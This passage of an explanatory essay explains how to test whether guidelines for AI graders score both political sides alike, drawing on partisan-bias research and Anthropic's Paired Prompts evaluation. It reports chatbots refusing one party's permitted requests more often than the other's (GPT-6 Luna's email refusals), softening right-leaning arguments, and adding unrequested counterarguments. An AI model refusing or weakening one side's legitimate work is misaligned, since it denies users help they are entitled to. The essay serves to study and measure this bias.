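A language model could draft reversals for a long guideline in minutes. It could also write several versions of each rule, from mild to harsh, so that a mixed panel could choose the closest match. But the drafts might be milder than the originals, just as models softened the parties' language in Peters and colleagues' tests.

The author can check for softening by asking the model to reverse its reversal in a new conversation. Suppose the original rule is "Mark down an answer that calls supporters of ID laws racists." The model reverses this to "Mark down an answer that questions the motives of people who oppose ID laws." In the new conversation, it reverses that to "Mark down an answer that questions the motives of people who support ID laws." The accusation of racism has disappeared, so the first reversal was too mild.

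Reversing the text twice and comparing the result with the original would miss a consistent mismatch. If a model always swaps "suppress votes" with "make voting too easy", the second reversal will restore the original text exactly, even though "suppress votes" is much harsher. People from both sides therefore still need to read the drafts. It would also be sensible to reverse the text with a different model from the one that will grade the answers. Otherwise, the grading model's judgments about which phrases are equally harsh would influence the review of its own guideline.

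An AI model can also review the reversed text, using a new conversation so that it hasn't just read the original. But several models can agree and still share the same political lean, so their approval is better suited to a first pass than a final decision.

### How partisan are reviewers likely to be?

The review relies on people to rate political text, and they tend to rate it more highly when it suits their side. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) combined 51 experiments involving more than 18,000 American participants. Each experiment used the same material in two versions, one that suited a participant's politics and one that did not.

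In a 1979 experiment, people who supported or opposed the death penalty rated studies of whether it deters murder. The studies used the same methods, but the researchers varied the results. Both groups thought a study was better when its results supported their view. In a 2003 experiment, Democrats and Republicans preferred whichever welfare policy they believed their own party supported.

Ditto and colleagues measured the effect as a correlation, r, which would be 0 if political fit made no difference. The average was 0.245. It was 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives, and the difference between them was not statistically reliable. If equal numbers of people see each version, a correlation of r corresponds to a gap of

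d = 2r ÷ √(1 − r²)

standard deviations. For r = 0.245, d is about 0.5. If the ratings follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen rating of congenial material would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of uncongenial material about 64% of the time.

If ratings in a guideline review have a standard deviation of 1.2 points and reviewers are as partisan as the people in these experiments, each reviewer would add about 0.3 points to a rule that suits their side and subtract about 0.3 from one that doesn't, a gap of about 0.6 points. These errors cancel on an evenly divided panel, but a panel that is three-quarters left-leaning would rate two equally fair rules about 0.3 points apart.

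Reviewers may not notice this. When Ditto and colleagues surveyed 951 visitors to a research website, Democrats thought the average Republican was much more biased than the average Democrat, and Republicans thought the reverse. Choosing more intelligent reviewers might not help. Duarte and colleagues cite a finding that people with higher IQs think of more reasons for their own side of an argument but not more reasons for the other side.

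Small panels also produce unreliable averages. With six reviewers for each version and the same standard deviation, chance would produce a difference of one point or more about 15% of the time. The author would need about 64 reviewers for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of half a standard deviation. Most authors will have far fewer, so they should pay more attention to the written objections than to small differences in ratings.

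### Are the two sides really equally biased?

The psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Jost criticised Ditto and colleagues' conclusion. They argued that the experiments covered an unrepresentative set of topics, which researchers had chosen partly to avoid differences between the sides, and that it can be rational to judge new information by what one already believes. They also accused social psychology of creating a false equivalence between liberals and conservatives.

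On the choice of topics, the team replied in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (Ditto et al., 2019) that the experiments covered many of the main disputes in American politics, including abortion, guns, immigration and taxes. Most of the original researchers hadn't set out to compare liberals with conservatives, so they had little reason to seek a particular result. But the team had no evidence that the topics were representative, and doubted that anyone could define a representative set.

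Their reply about rationality depends on a distinction in Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for updating beliefs:

new odds = old odds × strength of the new evidence

Suppose someone thinks the odds are 4 to 1 that the death penalty deters murder. They then read a study whose result is three times as likely if the death penalty does not deter murder. Their new odds should be 4 to 3. They can still reasonably believe in deterrence, because their old belief counts. But if they dismiss the study because they dislike its result, the odds stay at 4 to 1, and no later study could change their mind if they treat it the same way.

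Ditto and colleagues therefore included only experiments that asked people to judge the new material itself, and excluded those that measured only their general opinion afterwards. This makes a fully rational explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a very surprising result is sometimes a sign of a faulty study. The original paper acknowledged that such explanations are notoriously hard to eliminate. The evidence of bias is also weaker in the experiments that used party labels, since people may learn something about a policy from which party supports it.

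Ditto et al. answered the objection about false equivalence by saying that psychologists have reason to watch for a liberal bias in their field and can still watch for other biases. They also warned against broad claims that one side is more biased than the other, because which side is more biased can vary by topic and over time.

That reply defends the research, but even if both sides are equally partisan, one side's beliefs may be better founded than the other's. Reviewers of a guideline can account for this by labeling an asymmetry as justified.

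Reviewers' errors also won't necessarily cancel on every rule, even if both sides are equally partisan on average. Right-leaning reviewers might be more partisan about a rule on policing, and left-leaning reviewers about a rule on abortion. The author should look at each side's ratings separately before averaging them, especially when one side rates both versions the same and the other does not.

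### Would a mixed panel solve the problem?

Duarte and colleagues think that a politically mixed group will do better because its members' biases begin to cancel out. Ditto et al. (2015), in *Political Bias is Tenacious*, agree that more conservatives in social psychology would make it easier to spot flaws in research with built-in liberal assumptions. They are less confident that this would correct the problem, since scientists with strong commitments may use their skill to resist any challenge to those commitments.

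A reviewer can find a slant in a guideline without getting it removed. For example, a conservative reviewer may point out that "social justice" is a term of the left, and a liberal author may then write an excellent defence of keeping it. To prevent this, the review could require someone from the other side to approve each asymmetry the author defends before it goes into the guideline. That person might refuse everything, so a written record of both arguments is also useful.

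People can sometimes find slants against a side they don't belong to. Duarte and five coauthors gave examples of bias against conservatives, though none of the six identified as conservative. But they were looking for that bias and had thought about the problem for years. An ordinary reviewer with an hour to read a guideline will probably miss more.

### Does a reversal change people's judgements?

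*Detecting and Punishing Unconscious Bias* (Tetlock, Mitchell and Anastasopoulos, 2013) reports an experiment that comes close to a turnabout test of a rule. The researchers asked 95 managers on business courses at Berkeley about an imaginary technology that could detect unconscious attitudes. Some managers read that it would detect racism against African Americans, others read that it would detect anti-Americanism among American Muslims, and the rest read about no particular use. The table shows average support for the technology on a scale from 1 to 9.

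| | To detect racism | To detect anti-Americanism |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 5.75 | 4.14 |
| Moderates | 4.90 | 4.91 |
| Conservatives | 4.23 | 5.90 |

Liberals and conservatives swapped positions when the target changed, while moderates hardly moved. The comparisons between liberals and conservatives involved only about 20 people each, so the exact figures are uncertain. The two uses weren't perfect mirrors, because a biased manager in the racism version might damage employees' careers, while a security lapse in the other version might lead to a death. Some people could reasonably support the technology for one purpose and not the other.

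The managers' reasons changed too. When the target was racism, conservatives worried more about false accusations and liberals more about failing to catch biased people. When the target was anti-Americanism, liberals were more likely to suspect the scientists of having a political agenda. Each reason is respectable on its own. Tetlock and colleagues concluded that in the racism version, liberals had adjusted their view of which error was worse to fit their politics.

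An author who records a reason for a justified asymmetry could do the same thing without realising it. The remedy is to reverse the reason as well. For example, a guideline might mark down unsupported claims of election fraud but not unsupported claims of voter suppression, on the grounds that false accusations damage trust in elections. False accusations of voter suppression could also damage that trust, so the reason supports marking down both. But "the evidence strongly supports this finding" is a sound reason whichever side the finding favours.

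After giving their opinions, the managers considered the other use of the technology. Those who had taken strong positions were more likely than moderates to reconsider, which suggests that a reversal can affect the people who most need it. But the overall change was small. On a scale from 1 (they had been too eager to embrace the technology) to 5 (they wouldn't change any judgement), managers who had started with the racism case averaged 4.69, and those who had started with the anti-Americanism case averaged 4.47. An author can use this effect once the blind ratings are in, by showing reviewers both versions and asking them to explain any difference.

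In 1984, Lord, Lepper and Preston compared this kind of question with a simple request to be fair by repeating the death-penalty study with two new sets of instructions. They told some participants to be as objective and unbiased as possible, and others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. The question corrected the bias more than the request to be fair.

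One likely explanation is that people who already think they are fair don't know what to change when someone tells them to be fair. The other instruction gives them a specific comparison to make. So "Is this rule unbiased?" is probably a weaker question on a review form than "Would you accept this rule if it protected the other party?" The evidence is indirect, because Lord and colleagues' participants judged research on the death penalty and the managers in Tetlock's experiment judged a technology. Neither experiment tested whether people who review a guideline this way find more slants in it.

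## How can one test whether a guideline scores both sides alike?

Reviewers can show that a rule is slanted, but not whether the slant changes scores. To find out, a developer can give raters matched answers from opposite political sides and compare the scores. Anthropic has published a test that compares matched answers, but it evaluates chatbots rather than guidelines.

### Anthropic's Paired Prompts

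In November 2025, Anthropic released an automated version of its Paired Prompts method. Each pair of prompts asks a chatbot for the same kind of help on the same topic, but from opposing political positions. The 1,350 pairs cover 150 topics and nine types of task, including essays, stories, jokes and assessments of evidence. An AI grader applies three measures to the answers:

| Measure | What the grader looks for |
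|---|---|
| Even-handedness | Whether the two answers are similarly helpful |
| Opposing perspectives | Whether an answer acknowledges counterarguments or uncertainty |
| Refusals | Whether the chatbot declines the request |

To measure even-handedness, the grader (Claude Sonnet 4.5) reads both answers and picks one of three options: A is better, B is better, or C, the two are similarly helpful. Before a language model writes a word, it gives each possible next word a probability. According to Anthropic's technical description of the method, *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, a pair of answers counts as even-handed if the grader gives "C" a probability above 0.5. The published score is the percentage of even-handed pairs.

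Suppose the grader gives C a probability of 0.45, A 0.40 and B 0.15. The pair fails, even though C is the most likely option. A pair with 0.55 for C passes, and so does one with 0.99.

The score also doesn't show which side got the better answers. Sonnet 4.5's own answers scored 94%, so about 81 of the 1,350 pairs failed. If the left got the better answer in 41 of those pairs and the right in 40, the model has no consistent lean. If the left got the better answer in all 81, the model leans left, but the score is still 94%.

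*After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (CITP Blog, Princeton University, 2026) describes an audit that recorded the direction of any lean. Two AI judges from different companies rated ChatGPT's election answers from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). Answers rated −2 and +2 average to zero on such a scale, so a developer needs both the signed average and the share of pairs that differ.

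### Two graders, one prompt

Two AI graders, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, agreed on 92% of even-handedness verdicts, compared with 85% for human graders. Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 agreed on 94%.

High agreement is easy to reach when most pairs deserve the same verdict. If two graders answered at random, each choosing "similarly helpful" 90% of the time, they would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of pairs. Kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.76 between the two Claude models but only 0.55 between Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Anthropic considers the human figure a better standard of comparison than the raw percentages or kappa. That comparison is uncertain because the human exercise may have contained a different share of even-handed pairs.

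In an appendix, Anthropic examined disagreements between Claude and GPT-5 on a sample of 250 prompts. The gap was widest for Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed two kinds of pair that Claude failed. In one, an answer was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked, for example by saying only that the issue was complex. In the other, one side's argument was clearly deeper or better organised.

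The two graders had the same instructions but seem to have applied "similarly helpful" differently, much as two people could read "loaded" differently in the voter-ID rule. A worked example of a polite non-answer, with its verdict, might have resolved the difference. Some of the disagreement could also have come from the scoring method. Anthropic couldn't see GPT-5's probabilities, so it used the letter GPT-5 wrote. A pair with 0.45 for C could pass under that method and fail under the one that uses probabilities.

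### Results for newer models

All six models that Anthropic tested in 2025 now have newer successors. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gave scores for two of its later models in April, and Financial Express' *Claude will answer ‘Where do I vote?’ and deliver election results* (2026) reported the company's October figures.

| Published | Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|
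| November 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| November 2025 | Grok 4 | 96% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| November 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| November 2025 | GPT-5 | 89% |
| November 2025 | Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |
| April 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 95% |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | 99% |

The rise to 99% may not come entirely from the models. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a technical report published with the model, Anthropic says that a small change to how its software grades answers in unusual formats slightly altered the scores of earlier models. A developer who compares two versions of a guideline should therefore score both in the same run, with the same software.

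*Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from The Stochastic Parrot, a website run largely by AI models, notes that Anthropic's pages gave no number of pairs, grader or margin of error for the 99%. The site ran its own test of 36 pairs. One outside grader passed Sonnet 5.5 on all 36 and Haiku 5.5 on 34, and another passed each model on 35. With so few pairs, the margins of error ranged from 82% to 100%, so the test can neither confirm the 99% nor cast much doubt on it.

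Its repeated runs are more useful for showing why testers need to try each version more than once. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna refused to write the Republican version of one email in 7 of 10 attempts, and the Democratic version in 1 of 10. If those are the true rates, a tester who tried each version once would see no difference 34% of the time, and 3% of the time would see only the Democratic version refused.

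A high score on matched requests doesn't rule out other kinds of lean. Claude Opus 4.8 scored within about a percentage point of Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 on even-handedness. But in a Washington Post test described in The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, 43% of its answers contained only left-leaning arguments, and the other 57% presented both sides. A chatbot can argue well for whichever side a user names and still lean left on open questions. A guideline could likewise score matched essays fairly and still reward one-sided answers to open questions, so the developer should test both.

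The Foundation for American Innovation, one of three independent organisations that Anthropic asked to assess its models, found that Sonnet 4.5 was more likely to soften arguments for right-leaning positions. Sonnet 4.5 also graded the 2025 evaluation. A grader that writes milder arguments for the right might also accept a mild argument as good enough, though nobody has shown that this affected the scores.

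The other two organisations found that Claude sometimes added opposing arguments that users hadn't asked for, for example in an email written to support a cause. Anthropic's evaluation treats more opposing perspectives as better, so it could reward an addition that spoils the email.

### Changing the guideline and keeping the answers

Paired Prompts and OpenAI's evaluation with questions of varying slant both keep the grading instructions fixed and compare chatbots. To test a guideline, the developer has to keep the answers fixed and change the guideline. The design and figures in the rest of this section are illustrative.

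The developer first collects matched answers on topics that the exemplars don't cover. For the voter-ID guideline, one question could be "Why do they want to punish success by taxing the rich?" and its counterpart "Why do they want to punish the poor by cutting benefits?" An answer that repeats either accusation as fact should get the same low score. The set also needs good answers to both questions, because a guideline could penalize faults equally and still give lower scores to one side's good answers.

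Ordinary questions belong in the test set too, because a test of only accusations and persuasive essays would miss much of what the guideline has to cover. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports, from an analysis of 250,000 conversations, that requests for voting advice made up only about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude. People more often asked where candidates stood on an issue.

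Raters then score the answers from 1 to 7 under the original guideline and under a version with the political sides reversed. The author can take the reversed version from the valence-swap review. The side gap is the left's average score minus the right's.

| Guideline | Average for the left's answers | Average for the right's answers | Side gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.6 | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| Reversed | 4.3 | 4.1 | 0.2 |

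The left leads under both versions, so the guideline can't be the only cause. Some of the gap must come from elsewhere. The raters may lean left, or the left's answers may be slightly better because the author didn't match them perfectly. Let b stand for this background gap and t for the effect of the text. If reversing the text exactly reverses its effect, and the two parts simply add, then

original gap = b + t = 0.8

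reversed gap = b − t = 0.2

Adding the two equations and halving the result gives b = 0.5. Subtracting them and halving gives t = 0.3. The original text therefore adds 0.3 points to the left's lead, and the raters or the imperfect matching add 0.5. A developer who looked only at the original guideline might blame its text for the whole 0.8, but a gap of 0.5 would remain after rewriting it.

### When the two parts don't add

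The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the parts add. Suppose instead that raters who lean left accept a guideline that favours the left but ignore one that favours the right. Suppose also that the background gap is 0.2, the original text adds 0.6 and the reversed text changes nothing. The observed gaps would again be 0.8 and 0.2, but the original text's effect would be twice what the calculation gives.

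A third version of the guideline, without political exemplars, can help separate these explanations. If the parts add, the side gap under this version should be about 0.5, halfway between the gaps under the other two. If raters ignore the reversed text, the gap should be about 0.2. The check is imperfect, since raters with no political exemplars have to decide for themselves which words are loaded, and their politics may then matter more.

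Scores near the ends of the scale can also break the assumption. If the left's answers already average 6.8 out of 7, a text that favours the left can hardly raise that average. The developer can reduce this problem by choosing answers of middling quality.

The background gap of 0.5 could come from the raters' politics or from the quality of the answers, and the developer can separate the two by comparing raters from different parties. Suppose the left's answers lead by 0.9 among left-leaning raters and by 0.1 among right-leaning ones. The raters' politics move the lead by half the difference, 0.4, in opposite directions, so the effect cancels out on an evenly divided panel. The average lead of 0.5 is common to both groups, most likely because the left's answers are a little better.

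Because an AI grader has no party membership to compare, the developer can instead add pairs in which only a party's name changes. Any consistent gap in scores within these pairs then comes from the grader or the guideline.

Pairs on which the evidence favours one side need a separate average, because a gap there can be a justified asymmetry.

### A randomised comparison

The reversed text shows how much the original favors one side. To test whether mirrored exemplars would reduce that bias, a developer can randomly assign raters to one of two versions of the guideline, which share the same rule and have four exemplars each.

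| | One-sided version | Mirrored version |
|---|---|---|
| Low-scoring exemplars | Two from the right | One from each side |
| High-scoring exemplars | Two from the left | One from each side |

It is important that the guidelines being compared have the same number of examples. If the developer compared the original two voter-ID examples with the completed four, any improvement might come from having more examples rather than from mirroring them.

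Both groups score the same pairs of answers. The developer separates the two halves of each pair and mixes in answers about recipes or homework, because raters who notice the pairs may start giving matching scores on purpose. Raters also shouldn't know that another version of the guideline exists. The outcome is the change in the side gap, calculated as the one-sided group's gap minus the mirrored group's.

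Raters should work the same way in the test as they do when they produce training data. If they normally compare two answers to the same question, a test in which they score answers one at a time could show a bias that comparison would cancel.

### How many ratings?

The number of ratings depends on how small a change the developer wants to detect. Suppose it is 0.3 points. A pair rating is the difference between one rater's scores for the two halves of a pair, and these differences have a standard deviation of 1.2. For independent pair ratings, each group needs

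n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.2² ÷ 0.3² ≈ 251

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided 5% test, which would show a change in 5% of trials if the exemplars made no difference. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a true change of 0.3 points.

Ratings from the same person are not independent, because someone who is lenient towards the left on one topic will probably be lenient towards it on the next. The intraclass correlation measures this dependence as the share of total variation that comes from lasting differences between raters. If each rater scores m pairs and the correlation is ρ, the developer must multiply the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 pairs per rater and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95, and each group needs about 490 pair ratings.

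| Pairs per rater | Pair ratings per group | Raters per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | About 300 | 61 |
| 20 | About 490 | 25 |
| 100 | About 1,490 | 15 |

Each additional rating from the same people helps less, and even with unlimited pairs, each group would need at least 13 raters. With groups this small, the formula also slightly underestimates how many raters are needed. The version with 20 pairs per rater requires 1,960 scores, which would cost about $2,000 or more at Lambert's estimate of at least a dollar per human judgement.

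A correlation of 0.05 could be too low for political answers. If left-leaning raters favour the left by 0.9 points and right-leaning raters by 0.1, as in the earlier example, an evenly divided group has a correlation of about 0.11 from politics alone. Each group would then need about 780 pair ratings. The developer can avoid most of this increase by randomising left-leaning and right-leaning raters separately and adjusting for party in the analysis.

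An AI grader makes the trial much smaller, because it can score the same pairs under both versions without remembering the first. The trial then measures how much each pair's gap changes between versions. If the gaps under the two versions correlate at 0.8, about 50 pairs are enough to detect the same 0.3-point change. However, the result applies only to that grader, so a developer who switches models has to repeat the test.

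In the Princeton audit of ChatGPT, researchers sent each question twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off, to compare the effect of memory with the ordinary variation between runs. A developer using an AI grader can likewise score each answer twice under each version of the guideline. If the scores differ as much between two runs of the same version as between the two versions, there is little reason to blame the worked examples.

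### What if the test finds no difference?

Two versions may still differ even if a trial finds no statistically reliable change. Suppose the side gap is 0.05 points larger in the one-sided group. In a trial of the size described above, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.16 to 0.26, so a change of 0.3 is unlikely but a change of 0.2 is still plausible.

If the true change were 0.1, the trial would detect it only about 15% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take nine times as many ratings. The developer should therefore decide before the trial how large a change would matter, and afterwards report the interval instead of declaring the guideline neutral.

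Opposite effects on different topics can also cancel out in the average, as effects on different documents partly did in Popov's filename test. Analyzing each topic separately could reveal this, but each would need its own full sample. Assimilation in some raters could also cancel out contrast in others.

The comparison also cannot find a slant that both versions share. If the rule itself favours one side, it does so in both groups, so the slant cancels out when the developer subtracts one gap from the other. The developer needs the reversed text to find it.

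The trial may miss some effects because it uses a fixed set of answers. Training can turn a small difference in reward into a large difference in behaviour. Suppose the exemplars make raters deduct 0.1 points less for repeating the left's accusation than for repeating the right's, and these scores serve directly as the reward. Under the formula for full optimisation, the odds of repeating the left's accusation rather than the right's rise by a factor of e^(0.1/β). A smaller β lets training change the model more, so the factor grows from a negligible 1.1 at β = 1 to about 7.4 at β = 0.05.

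The effects of training can also spread to material that the raters never saw. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* used reinforcement learning to make models treat paired opposing viewpoints with equal fairness and depth. The training reduced hidden political bias, and the improvement carried over to benchmarks outside the training data. If fairness learned in training can carry over this way, an accidental bias towards one side might too.

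To check, the developer can train two copies of a small chatbot, one on ratings made under each version of the guideline, and give both copies a test like Paired Prompts. Training is partly random, so two copies can differ even with identical ratings. The developer therefore needs several runs per version to see whether the difference between versions is larger than the difference between runs of the same version. The large chatbot that the developer plans to release may still respond to the ratings differently from the small one, so the developer would have to test it too after training.
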